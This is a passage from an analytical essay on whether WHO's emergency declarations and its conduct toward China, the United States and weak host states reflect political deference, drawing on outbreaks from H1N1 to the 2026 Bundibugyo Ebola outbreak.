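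Then the pandemic turned out milder than most people had feared, and the complaint reversed. Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, to the benefit of drug companies. In 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that some experts behind WHO's earlier advice on pandemic influenza had taken money from makers of influenza drugs. WHO added to the suspicion by keeping the names of most Emergency Committee members secret until the emergency ended.

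The payments concerned guidance that WHO had issued years earlier, so they are weak evidence about the declaration of April 2009. In 2011, a review under the IHR reported no evidence of malfeasance but criticised WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. The charge still mattered because it meant that, within about a year, governments had pressed WHO to hold back and politicians had then accused it of going too far over the same virus.

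If a false alarm makes a secretariat more cautious, the effect should have appeared in the next emergency, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Most MERS cases were in Saudi Arabia. WHO learned of the disease in September 2012 and first convened a committee in July 2013, 290 days later. The committee met ten times and never recommended a declaration, even after South Korea had 186 cases and 38 deaths in 2015. In its last statement, the committee warned that countries would "remain at significant risk for further outbreaks".

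MERS is probably the best candidate in the table for deference to a wealthy host state, Saudi Arabia. But the virus spread poorly outside hospitals, and a committee free of outside influence might still have declined to declare an emergency. Fear of another false alarm would also explain the decision.

### Three refusals in eastern Congo

Congo's health ministry announced an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, in April 2019 and on 14 June 2019. By then the outbreak had affected more than 2,100 people and two patients had died in Uganda. Most observers were surprised, according to The Lancet's *The politics of PHEIC* (2019). Tedros accepted the advice but insisted that the outbreak was an emergency.

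The June decision is the hardest in the record to reconcile with the treaty. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that the Ugandan cases "constitute international spread of disease", and asked other countries to "step up funding and support". These statements correspond closely to the three parts of the legal definition, yet the committee concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three.

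The committee's real concern seems to have been the effect of a declaration. Members "extensively debated the impact of a PHEIC declaration on the response", and the acting chair told reporters that a declaration would gain nothing and might do a lot of damage. Neighbouring countries could close their borders and airlines could stop flying, which would keep responders and supplies out. When the declaration finally came, Fletcher (2019), in *Ebola Emergency Shadowed By Cross-Border Risks, Funding Gaps & Vaccine Challenges*, described the same trade-off, in which a declaration might bring more aid but threatened the free movement and trade that people in the region relied on.

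The committee reversed its position and recommended a declaration on 17 July, after a case in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border. It also thought that the world was not paying enough attention. Both this decision and the earlier refusal were based partly on the side effects of a declaration.

Congo's government doesn't appear to have been the main obstacle, though it had reservations. Its health minister, Oly Ilunga, accepted the declaration but said he hoped it was not the result of pressure from groups that wanted to raise money, raising the possibility of political pressure in favour of an alarm. The committee had also worried about how neighbouring governments would react. Like Congo, they were in no position to threaten WHO's budget, but the risk that they would close their borders could increase the expected harm from a declaration. A weak state can therefore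 slow an alarm about another country's outbreak without asking WHO for anything.

### Mpox and the committee's authority

Up to 2022, the Director-General had always followed the committee's advice on whether to declare an emergency. Villarreal (2022), in *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level*, saw this as a sign of very high deference to the experts. Committees met in private and usually decided by consensus, so outsiders rarely learned how members had split.

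Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, was an exception. Britain reported a case to WHO on 7 May 2022, and within weeks the virus was spreading in dozens of countries that had never had an outbreak. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in June. In July nine members were still against it and six were in favour, but Tedros declared one.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat et al., 2025) identifies the 2022 mpox declaration as the first time a Director-General overruled a committee. It also finds that the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition clearly and in substance. Members noted that few patients needed hospital care but that the virus was spreading in places where it was new, facts that could support either decision.

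The override shows that Tedros could also have declared an emergency in June 2019, despite the experts' advice to wait. That advice gave him political cover for the delay, as it did in January 2020, but it did not legally bind him either time.

The countries most affected by mpox were rich ones in Europe and North America, and other governments were unlikely to ban travellers from Spain or the United States over it. Because the affected countries had little to lose from a declaration, it was easier to overrule the committee, and the decision should not be treated as a test of WHO's willingness to resist political pressure.

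### Twelve days in May 2026

Bundibugyo virus had probably been spreading for at least a month before WHO learned of the outbreak. According to Think Global Health's (2026) reconstruction from public information, the US CDC estimated that the first infection occurred around 1 April, while the Red Cross thought that three of its workers, who later died, had caught the virus in late March. The first suspected patient known to WHO was a nurse in the city of Bunia who fell ill on 24 April.

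On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area of Ituri province. Four health workers had died there within four days, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Response teams went to investigate. The tests that Congolese clinics normally use are designed for the Zaire species of Ebola virus and did not detect Bundibugyo. Early symptoms also resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the area.

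Only one laboratory in the country, in Kinshasa, could test for Bundibugyo. According to Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to get there from a province at war. The Intercept (2026) reports that the laboratory analysed them on 14 May. The laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May, the same day Uganda confirmed its first case.

Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, before any committee had met. WHO cited the earlier epidemic in the same two provinces, Ituri and North Kivu, as a reason to expect further spread. WHO had taken 350 days to declare that epidemic a PHEIC, in 2019. On 20 May, Tedros told reporters he had decided "it was urgent to act immediately". By then, WHO was reporting almost 600 suspected cases, and 51 confirmed cases in Congo.

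Not all lawyers had expected the Director-General to be able to declare an emergency before convening a committee. In 2022, Villarreal interpreted the IHR as requiring the committee to be convened first. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Article 12 requires this only when the host state objects, so WHO can skip the step if the host state agrees. Objecting gains the host state little time, but the meeting gives it a place to argue its case and more people to persuade.

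Two days after the declaration, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Parwaz Radio's *Rubio says WHO was 'a little late' on identifying Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports an unnamed State Department official's explanation that WHO had taken ten days to confirm the outbreak, so the response, then four days old, could have begun ten days earlier.

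The arithmetic assumes that somebody could have confirmed the virus on the day of the first alert, but no laboratory in Ituri could do that. Confirmation also wasn't WHO's job. Tedros replied that WHO supports a country's work and doesn't replace it. WHO's director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, told The Intercept, "WHO does not declare. It's the member states who declare." He meant the announcement of an outbreak inside a country, not a PHEIC.

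A stronger version of Rubio's complaint is that between 5 and 15 May, WHO knew something was killing health workers but made no public announcement until the test results came in. *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* lists other warning signs from those ten days, including a surge of patients with similar symptoms in Mongbwalu and heavy traffic across the Ugandan border. WHO could have published a notice about an unidentified, deadly illness, which might have put hospitals in Kampala on guard a few days earlier. The Independent Panel made much the same criticism of WHO's caution in January 2020.

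But nothing in the public record suggests that politics caused the ten-day wait, and genuine uncertainty is enough to explain it. Congo and Uganda cooperated, the missing evidence was a test result, and WHO declared an emergency within two days of getting it.

The US government had also left WHO and stopped funding it, and the unnamed official accused WHO of covering up the COVID-19 pandemic for China. A government that wants to blame WHO can apparently do so even when WHO declares an emergency in 12 days, so blame is poor evidence of whether WHO was late. A Director-General who expects criticism from Washington either way also has one less reason to act fast.

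### What happened after the declaration

The host states faced some of the consequences they might have feared. Within days, and against WHO's advice, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Donors quickly promised money, but on 28 May the African Union's health agency said pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week.

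A health minister watching from another country would have learned that reporting an outbreak openly brings travel bans at once and aid less reliably. The minister might also have noticed that the two affected countries fared differently. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* reports that Uganda's outbreak ended on 27 August after 20 confirmed cases. Congo had 7,890 by late September. By 2 December it had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

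Uganda and Congo had the same alarm on the same day. Uganda started with a handful of imported cases and a stable government, while eastern Congo had a war, displaced people and weeks of undetected spread. In September, Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* that responders in Congo were missing their targets on all five measures examined, including contact tracing, testing and safe burials.

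### The outbreak that WHO did not declare

In the same month, WHO was also dealing with a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *MV Hondius*, but it did not declare a PHEIC. People usually catch hantavirus from rodents, but the strain on the ship seemed to be passing between people, and Britain had notified WHO and other countries. By 13 May there were 11 cases and three deaths, a death rate of 27%, compared with 33% among the suspected Ebola cases that WHO cited in its declaration.

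In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference mainly to how the viruses spread. Hantavirus seldom passes between people, and past outbreaks have died out. Ebola spreads through households, hospitals and funerals, and it had already reached a city of several million. They also think politics played a part. The West African epidemic gave WHO strong reasons to act early on Ebola in particular, and governments associate Ebola with disaster in a way they don't with hantavirus.

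WHO declared an emergency in two poor African countries but not over a ship whose passengers several richer states were helping. The expected number of further infections differed so much between the two cases that favouritism is a poor explanation.

### The reasons committees give

The committees' published statements show at least the reasons they were willing to give. Mullen and colleagues collected all 66 statements that committees had issued by early 2020, covering nine events. For each statement, they recorded which of the three parts of the legal definition the committee mentioned, the language it used, and other themes, such as gaps in knowledge about the virus or an approaching mass gathering. They left out press conferences because what comes up there depends on what journalists ask.

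One analysis found that committees applied the definition of an emergency inconsistently. When the Zika committee recommended a declaration in February 2016, it mentioned neither a risk of international spread nor a need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee mentioned both that year but recommended against a declaration. Committees gave gaps in knowledge as part of their reason for calling H1N1 and Zika extraordinary, but they never called MERS or COVID-19 extraordinary, although both were caused by viruses new to science. They treated the hajj as a risk for the spread of polio but not of MERS.

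Committees also disagreed about what it means for an event to require a coordinated response. For H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa, it was enough that the event needed coordination. For the outbreak in western Congo in 2018, the committee thought a PHEIC unnecessary because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive", an interpretation under which a good early response counts against a declaration.

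Hemmat and colleagues extended the work to 101 statements on ten events, from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher read every statement and drew up categories from the text rather than from a fixed list of criteria, and the whole team then agreed on the themes. They confirmed the inconsistency and also found that committees had begun to explain themselves at greater length. The average statement was 1,020 words before COVID-19 and has been 2,992 words since. Much of the extra text is about case numbers, transmission rates and conflicts of interest.

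Mullen and colleagues record that the H1N1 committee found all three parts of the definition satisfied, while Hemmat and colleagues say that it justified the declaration without explicitly calling the event extraordinary. Since the two studies disagree about such a short text, some of the inconsistency they report may come from how the researchers read it. A committee may also have discussed a criterion at length and left it out of the summary.

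Several lawyers think poor drafting is only part of the problem. David Fidler, an American specialist in international law, argued in 2019 that the outbreak in eastern Congo had met the treaty's criteria well before WHO declared it an emergency. Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott argued that the committee had relied on considerations that are not in the treaty, such as whether a declaration would be useful. Villarreal repeats their description of the committee as a "black-box". *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Opinio Juris, 2020) similarly criticizes how WHO applied the rules to COVID-19.

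The defence of the 2019 refusals is that the law leaves room for judgement. KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation* summarises Johan Giesecke's reply to critics, written for WHO's advisory group on infectious hazards, which stressed that the decision lies with the Director-General. The treaty's definition of an emergency is vague and Article 12 mentions interference with traffic, so an official who considers border closures is still acting within the treaty.

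Discretion over whether an event is extraordinary is a good defence in borderline cases like mpox, but it doesn't justify the decision of June 2019, because the committee had just called that outbreak extraordinary. The only remaining criterion was whether the outbreak "potentially" required a coordinated international response, and the committee was asking for international money in the same statement. Under Article 12, the Director-General must determine whether an event is a PHEIC, not whether declaring one would be helpful.

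This evidence doesn't show that governments caused the odd decisions. Committees applied the criteria loosely both when they recommended declarations and when they refused them, and for host countries as different as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Congo. Neither study tested whether the host state's power made a difference. Vague reasons do make political pressure easier to hide, because a committee that gave in to a government could publish much the same statement as one that didn't.

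### Does a powerful host state mean a later alarm?

Seven of the PHEICs in the table have a usable delay. Three had poor host states with little influence, and the delays were 12, 138 and 350 days. In the other four, the hosts included the United States, Brazil, China and Britain, and the delays were 7, 30, 62 and 77 days. The median is 138 days for the weaker hosts and 46 for the stronger ones. On these figures, WHO has been slower to declare emergencies in weak states.

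The difference could easily be chance. If we rank the seven delays from shortest to longest, there are 35 ways to pick three of them, and in seven of those the three rank at least as high in total as the actual three. So a gap this large would turn up one time in five even if power made no difference. Moving Brazil into the weaker group leaves the figure at one in five, and counting H1N1 from Mexico's report raises it to almost one in three.

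Differences between the diseases weaken this comparison more than chance does. All three outbreaks in weak states were Ebola, and none of the four in stronger states was, so we cannot separate the effect of a weak host state from the effect of Ebola. Ebola usually spreads through close contact with people who are visibly ill, so it can stay in one region for months, while influenza and the new coronavirus crossed oceans within weeks.

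Comparing two outbreaks in Congo avoids both difficulties. The host state, the region and the Director-General were the same in 2018 and 2026, and the viruses were close relatives, but WHO took 350 days to declare an emergency in the first outbreak and 12 in the second. Host-state power can't explain that difference. In 2026 there was no approved vaccine, whereas responders in 2018 had an effective experimental one. The first confirmed cases in 2026 also included one abroad. By then, Tedros had faced criticism over COVID-19 and had overruled a committee once. Any of these might explain the change, but one pair of outbreaks isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

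The dates also miss some of the ways a powerful state could cause delay. The count begins when WHO hears of an outbreak, so a government could conceal one for a month without adding to the measured delay. The count also doesn't reflect the quality of the information WHO received afterwards, and poor information was a large part of the problem in January 2020. The table includes an outbreak only if a Director-General convened a committee or declared an emergency, so it would omit any case in which a government persuaded WHO to do neither.

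The delays vary so much that we would need about 60 emergencies with weak hosts and 60 with powerful ones to have an 80% chance of detecting even a twofold difference in delay between the two groups. This assumes that future delays are as scattered as these seven. WHO has declared nine emergencies in 17 years, and at that rate 120 would take more than two centuries.

Researchers can get larger samples by studying decisions that WHO makes more often. Ge's study of outbreak bulletins, for instance, found that a country's political distance from the United States mattered. But a bulletin does much less harm to a host state than a PHEIC, so WHO might publish bulletins about a country freely and still hesitate to declare a PHEIC that its government would object to.

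## Money, appointments and the charge of deference to powerful states

WHO has declared too few emergencies for their dates to show whether it defers to powerful states. Critics who believe it does usually point instead to who funds WHO, who chooses its head, and how it has treated China since the declaration of January 2020. Governments and WHO produce new evidence on these questions every year, even without an emergency.

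### The accusation and the defence

The Trump administration has made the charge most forcefully. *Politicising pandemics* (King and Lugg, 2023) quotes the president's complaint of 7 April 2020 that WHO was funded by the United States, "yet very China centric". A week later he announced that he was suspending American payments. On 18 May he sent Tedros a letter accusing WHO of ignoring early warnings and repeating Chinese claims that it should have doubted. He gave it 30 days to commit to major improvements or lose the money permanently. The letter cited reports in *The Lancet* from December 2019 about a virus in Wuhan, but the journal replied that it had published nothing on the outbreak until 24 January.

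When the United States left WHO in January 2026, it gave much the same reasons. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) accuses WHO of declaring the emergency late, praising China despite signs of a cover-up, and failing to show independence from its member states. In *Termination of US Membership in the World Health Organization*, Rubio and Kennedy went further and described WHO's agenda as "driven by nations hostile to American interests", but they didn't name the nations or give an example.

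Taiwan complains that WHO ignored its warning about the outbreak in Wuhan. 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, reports that Jim O'Neill, the US deputy health secretary, repeated this complaint when the United States withdrew from WHO. The warning was an email of 31 December 2019, which Taiwan published the following April. It mentioned at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia, said the patients had been "isolated for treatment", and asked WHO for information. Taiwanese officials say any doctor would infer from the isolation that the disease might be contagious. That inference is reasonable, but doctors also isolate patients as a precaution, and WHO learned of the outbreak from other sources the same day. The email gave WHO a reason to ask China harder questions, but it does not prove that WHO suppressed a warning.

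François Godement, a French specialist on China, makes a better case than either government. In *Fighting the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020), he accuses Tedros of an "evident bias" towards accepting China's statements at face value, but he doesn't think China bought it. In his view, international organisations court China because of its geopolitical weight, its ability to assemble votes and "above all its capacity to say no". On this account, WHO would defer to China even if China paid it nothing.

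WHO's defence is that it has to be diplomatic with every host state because it can't compel any of them. Tedros justified his praise of Beijing by saying that WHO needed its cooperation. This defence has some merit, since WHO's officials were also afraid of offending Guinea in 2014, and Guinea was neither rich nor powerful. But it can't explain why WHO publicly rebuked Tanzania in 2019 and thanked China four months later, since WHO could compel neither.

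On 24 January 2020 Trump also praised China, thanking it on Twitter for its "efforts and transparency", although his government had intelligence agencies and WHO did not. A politician may flatter China to get a trade deal, and a health official may do so to get patient data, so WHO's praise alone doesn't show that China had special influence over the organization.

### Who pays for WHO

WHO gets its money from fixed dues, which member states owe mainly according to the size of their economies, and from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations and other bodies. Dehury (2022), in *Relevance of the world health organization in a multipolar world*, reports that dues fell from around 62% of the budget in the 1970s to 18%. The rest is voluntary, and in 2020 and 2021 donors tied 88% of it to particular purposes, so they decided the use of roughly 70% of WHO's income.

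The share of WHO's budget covered by dues has since risen, partly because the budget has shrunk. According to 林, WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. States had also agreed to raise dues by 20%. Even if the United States pays nothing, dues should cover about a quarter of the smaller budget.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the pandemic | More than $860 million | $86 million |
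| 2022 and 2023 | More than $1.2 billion | $156 million |
| 2025 and 2026, to August | Dues unpaid and other funding stopped | $320 million |

The first row follows from Godement's estimate that China paid less than a tenth of what the United States did. The second comes from Polskie Radio, which puts the American share at about 18% of WHO's budget. China's figure in the last row comes from Sassmannshausen's *China Confirms Song Li’s WHO Leadership Bid* (2026).

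In January 2020 the United States, which later accused WHO of bias, was paying it about ten times as much as China was. If money bought gentle treatment, WHO should have been far more anxious to please Washington than Beijing. American money also gave the donor more control, because most of it was voluntary, while China paid mostly dues. HHS's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* puts average American payments in recent years at $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, so the government could have withheld more than four-fifths of the total without breaking any obligation.

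Money could still have mattered if WHO took American funding for granted and hoped for more from China. Godement himself mentions this hope, and China has encouraged it. In May 2020 Xi promised $2 billion over two years to help affected countries, especially developing ones. Dehury describes this as a grant to WHO, but Xi did not offer it to WHO in particular. In May 2025 Vice-Premier Liu Guozhong promised another $500 million over five years. 林 reports that seventeen months later nobody could find a record of any payment. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) also describes China's voluntary giving in 2025 as low.

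The summer of 2025 was a reasonable test of the theory that hope of Chinese money keeps WHO quiet. The United States had stopped paying, WHO was laying off staff, and China had just promised half a billion dollars, so WHO should have been at its quietest. But within weeks of the promise, it published a report saying that China had withheld evidence about the origin of COVID-19. The test isn't perfect, because outside experts wrote the report and had been working on it for years. Still, Tedros repeated the criticism when he could have let it pass without comment.

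Godement's comparison with the UN refugee agency also suggests that the size of China's contributions doesn't explain why UN officials flatter it. Every year, he writes, the agency praises China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of building roads, ports and railways abroad that has no obvious connection to refugees. In 2018 China gave the agency $1.3 million in earmarked money, and the United States gave it $1.6 billion.

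### Withdrawal as a threat

The Soviet Union walked out of WHO before the United States did. It announced its departure in February 1949, and its eastern European allies followed over the next year or so. They complained that WHO was expensive, gave them too little help and served American interests. WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, so WHO listed them as inactive members. They returned in the later 1950s, after WHO agreed to accept a token payment for their arrears.

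The Soviet Union accused WHO of working for Washington in 1949, and the United States accused it of working for Beijing in 2020. Both accusations could be true. But they show that a government may call WHO captured whenever it is losing arguments there, so the accusation needs other evidence to support it.

The United States has a stronger legal basis for leaving than the Soviet Union had, because it reserved the right to leave when it joined. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reports that a joint resolution of Congress allows withdrawal only if the country pays what it owes for the current fiscal year. The United States paid no dues for 2024 or 2025. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the debt at $278 million and reports that WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until the United States pays.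 The State Department has said the country won't pay. By October 2026, according to Sassmannshausen, the debt was $280.9 million and the United States faced the suspension of its voting rights, a penalty that makes sense only for a current member.

The United States' withdrawal did WHO a great deal of damage, and any future Director-General will know that. 林 reports that headquarters went from 76 departments to 34 and that WHO abolished about 1,280 posts.

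It is less clear what behaviour this punishment would encourage. Washington's stated grievance is that WHO was too soft on China, so a Director-General who fears a repeat has a reason to be harder on China, perhaps harder than the evidence warrants. But a threat works only if the target believes that better behaviour will avert it, and WHO had reason to doubt this. It could not change in 2026 how it had acted six years earlier, and that May American officials said it had been late again, even though it had quickly declared an emergency over Ebola. The United States has also used up most of its leverage, because it has no more money to withhold and can now only offer to rejoin.

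AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that WHO responded politely, expressing regret. WHO probably hopes the United States will return, as the Soviet bloc did, and as the United States did when President Biden, on his first day in office, cancelled Trump's first withdrawal. Still, the response gives some support to the claim that WHO is diplomatic with everyone.

### Who chooses the Director-General

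A Director-General serves for five years and can be re-elected once. Member states nominate the candidates. The Executive Board, made up of 34 member states, shortlists up to three, and each member state then casts one vote in a secret ballot at the annual assembly. The assembly first had a choice of candidates in 2017. When Chan won in 2006, Godement notes, the board put forward a single name for the assembly to approve.

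This system gives China much less power over the result than critics tend to assume. Tedros won in 2017 with 133 of 186 votes, and could have lost 39 of them to a rival and still had a majority. Godement thinks even China's influence can't explain such a margin, and attributes it to Tedros's standing as a candidate of the global South. Godement also points out that Chan was the first Chinese national to run a UN agency, but her best-known delay was over an outbreak in West Africa.

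The hope of re-election could still have influenced Tedros in January 2020, since he was halfway through his first term. But his second campaign doesn't suggest that he depended on China. Twenty-eight countries nominated him in 2021, most of them European, and China was not one of them. By then he had begun to criticise China in public. He was the only candidate in May 2022 and won almost every vote. The hope of re-election could explain his criticism of China at least as well as his earlier praise, because by 2021 the governments that nominated him wanted answers from Beijing.

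Elections in which every state has an equal vote give small states more influence than their financial contributions would. *WHO Executive Board Adopts Process For Election Of Next Director General* (Cullinan, 2026) lists the seven African members of the board that will draw up the next shortlist for Director-General. They include the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Mozambique, three of the world's ten poorest countries. Another is Guinea, which clashed with WHO over Ebola figures in 2014. A WHO official who hopes to lead the organisation has a reason to stay on good terms with a health ministry like Guinea's. This may help explain why WHO has been slow to offend weak states as well as strong ones.

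WHO's rules bar Tedros from a third term, and his second ends in August 2027. Channel Africa's *WHO names seven candidates for Director General* gives the field:

- Hanan Balkhy, WHO's director for the Eastern Mediterranean, nominated by Saudi Arabia
- Hans Kluge, WHO's director for Europe, nominated by Belgium
- Hanan Al-Kuwari, a former health minister, nominated by Qatar
- María Neira, a long-serving WHO department head, nominated by Spain
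- Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister, nominated by Indonesia
- Song Li, an official at China's National Health Commission, nominated by China
- Gevorg Tamamyan, an Armenian children's cancer doctor, nominated by Botswana

All seven candidates were still in the race on 23 November 2026, when *What Can WHO Director-General Candidates Offer Africa?* (Cullinan, 2026) reported on their pitches to African health ministers. They had answered member states' questions at a first forum in Geneva the week before. A second forum follows on 15 March 2027, and the assembly votes in May.

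China joined the Executive Board in May 2026, so it will help decide whether its own candidate reaches the final three. It has one of 34 votes there and one of nearly 200 at the assembly. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Sassmannshausen that he saw no "global appetite for a Chinese candidate" after COVID-19. If he is right, China's conduct in 2020 has lost it support in the election. If Song wins anyway, the next outbreak in China will test WHO's independence much more than the last one did.

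Newser's *US Says It Has Finalized Withdrawal From WHO* reports that the US administration also complains that none of WHO's chief executives has been American. That is true, even though the United States was by far WHO's largest contributor for most of the organization's history, which suggests that large contributions do not secure the top job.

### Taiwan's exclusion

The clearest evidence of deference to China concerns Taiwan, which has its own government and health system but is claimed by China as a province. Taiwan is not a member of WHO, but from 2009 to 2016 it attended the annual assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei", at the Director-General's invitation. Taiwan's president in those years was on good terms with Beijing. Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing distrusts, took office in May 2016, and the invitations stopped in 2017.

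China's attitude changed in 2017, while Taiwan's health system and its exposure to epidemics stayed the same. Chan was Director-General throughout, and she both sent the invitations and ended them. WHO did what China wanted both times. This is close to the comparison one would want for emergency declarations, in which only the wishes of a powerful state vary.

WHO says its members decide whether Taiwan can attend the assembly as an observer. One of its lawyers said in May 2020 that a Director-General invites an observer only when member states clearly support it. The assembly has repeatedly refused to put Taiwan's participation on its agenda. Most governments recognise Beijing, so they share the responsibility for Taiwan's exclusion. But Taiwan was admitted as an observer in 2009 without a vote by the members, so the secretariat had some discretion, which it used only with China's consent.

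Some WHO staff have gone further on Taiwan than the membership rules required. In a 2010 internal memo, WHO told staff to call the island "Taiwan, Province of China". A Taiwanese legislator made the memo public the next year. In March 2020 a reporter from a Hong Kong broadcaster asked WHO's Bruce Aylward by video whether the organization would reconsider Taiwan's membership. Aylward said he couldn't hear the question and asked for another. When she persisted, the call ended, and when she rang back, he told her they had already talked about China.

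Godement argues that Taiwan's status also led WHO to ignore its information in January 2020. Taiwan's email shows that it could reach WHO when it wanted to, and the contents wouldn't have settled whether the virus was spreading between people. Taiwan's exclusion from WHO probably did more harm later, when it was controlling the virus better than almost any other country and WHO avoided mentioning it as an example. This harmed public health but didn't delay the alarm.

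### The search for the virus's origin

WHO showed a great deal of deference in its early inquiries into the origin of the virus, but very little by the end. In January and February 2021, a joint team of Chinese and international scientists worked in Wuhan on terms that WHO and China had negotiated. Komesaroff and Dwyer (2023) point out in *The Question of the Origins of COVID-19 and the Ends of Science* that those terms did not include a forensic investigation of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Dominic Dwyer was one of the team's international members.

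The team's report, published on 30 March, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had not wanted the report to discuss a laboratory accident at all. They accepted a mention on condition that the report recommended no specific studies to follow it up. This is unusually direct evidence, because a participant described the demand and the published report was consistent with his account.

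Tedros criticised the report on the day it came out, saying that its assessment of a laboratory accident had not been extensive enough and that the international members had found it difficult to get raw data. In July 2021 he called for audits of laboratories in Wuhan and said there had been a "premature push" to rule out an accident. China rejected the plan. In March 2023, after Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic data from the Wuhan market online, he said China should have shared it three years earlier.

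WHO's advisory group on origins, which replaced the joint team, reported in June 2025. It found that most of the available evidence suggested that the virus had passed to people from animals. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not handed over material WHO had asked for, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

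The CDC's statement on the US withdrawal treats this report as another example of weakness. It objects that WHO rejected the possibility that scientists created the virus, even though China had refused to provide early sequences and laboratory records. But the group left open the separate possibility that scientists let a natural virus escape. The statement also treats the missing evidence as a sign that WHO wouldn't criticise China, although WHO had itself criticised China by publishing the list of what was missing.

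Komesaroff and Dwyer blame the United States for much of China's secrecy. They argue that there was never any substantive evidence of a laboratory leak, and that US accusations destroyed the trust a joint investigation needed. The accusations may well have made China less willing to help after the spring of 2020, but they can't explain why Chinese officials withheld the genome and patient data in January, before anyone outside the country had accused them of anything.

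Tedros may have become blunter because he had learned by 2021 that praise brought in little data, so he had less to lose by complaining. American pressure is another possible reason. The United States had already given notice that it would leave WHO when he first publicly expressed disappointment with China, on 5 January 2021, over delays in admitting the joint team. He may also have been more annoyed. On the access theory alone, WHO should have been at its most careful then, because China was the only possible source of most of the missing evidence.

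### How the criticism spread

The accusation of bias towards China became familiar partly because newspapers repeated it so often. King and Lugg used computerised text analysis to study more than 11,000 articles about WHO published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1980 and 2020. Coverage became more negative over the four decades. During global health crises, it was more negative and explicitly criticised WHO more. The 2020 coverage clearly showed attempts by Trump and his allies to shift blame onto WHO. On social media, people shared negative stories about WHO more than positive ones.

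Two national newspapers, neither friendly to Trump, can't represent the whole American press, and the effect might look different on cable television. A count of negative articles also can't show whether the criticism was fair, since WHO makes more mistakes worth reporting in a crisis than in a quiet year. King and Lugg call many of Trump's statements false or misleading, but some of his complaints about January 2020 were close to what WHO staff were saying privately.

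Their results are still a reason not to treat the volume of criticism as evidence. Coverage was growing more hostile long before Trump took office, and it would probably have worsened in 2020 whoever was president. A government that has handled an epidemic badly will find an audience already inclined to blame WHO. Trump first tried to leave WHO in an election year, while Americans were dying in large numbers, and he had an obvious interest in shifting attention to the organization.

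### Where WHO gave way

WHO gave way to China over Taiwan, over the terms of the 2021 study and over how it described China's conduct in early 2020. In each case China controlled something WHO wanted at the time, whether entry to the country, patient data or the votes of other governments. Tedros was much less deferential after the study was over, when he spoke from Geneva about what China had failed to provide. This pattern fits Godement's idea of a "capacity to say no" much better than it fits a theory about money.

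WHO's deference to China over Taiwan's seat doesn't mean that it would also delay an alarm to please China. The harm from excluding an observer is small and uncertain, and most member states accept the exclusion. An official who hides an emergency risks many lives and, if found out, their own career. But an official who has learned to avoid saying "Taiwan" in an interview is practised at anticipating what Beijing will dislike, and that habit probably sometimes affects risk assessments.

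Nearly all of this evidence is about the United States, which had no wish to stop WHO from declaring an emergency over H1N1 in 2009. There is no public record of it trying to stop any other PHEIC declaration, and its threats have been about money and blame after the event. Nobody therefore knows how WHO would behave if an outbreak began in the United States and the US government wanted it kept quiet.

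## Survey experiments on whether people believe WHO

Even an accurate, prompt alarm may change nothing if the people who hear it think WHO is biased. In signalling models, listeners discount advice from a biased source, and American politicians have spent years calling WHO biased. Political scientists have tested how much this matters by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same message. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the wording.

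### WHO compared with other experts

In April 2022, researchers showed 2,865 American adults four pieces of guidance that WHO had published to correct myths about COVID-19, on subjects such as masks and shared bottles of hand sanitiser. Some people read that the guidance came from "public health officials", and others read that it came from WHO. They rated how trustworthy it was on a four-point scale and said how likely they were to follow it. Naming WHO as the source made no statistically significant difference to either answer.

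This means that Americans on average trusted WHO about as much as their own officials. WHO's guidance could still have an effect, because everybody in the experiment saw guidance from some official source. The pandemic was also more than two years old at the time, and most people had probably made up their minds about masks.

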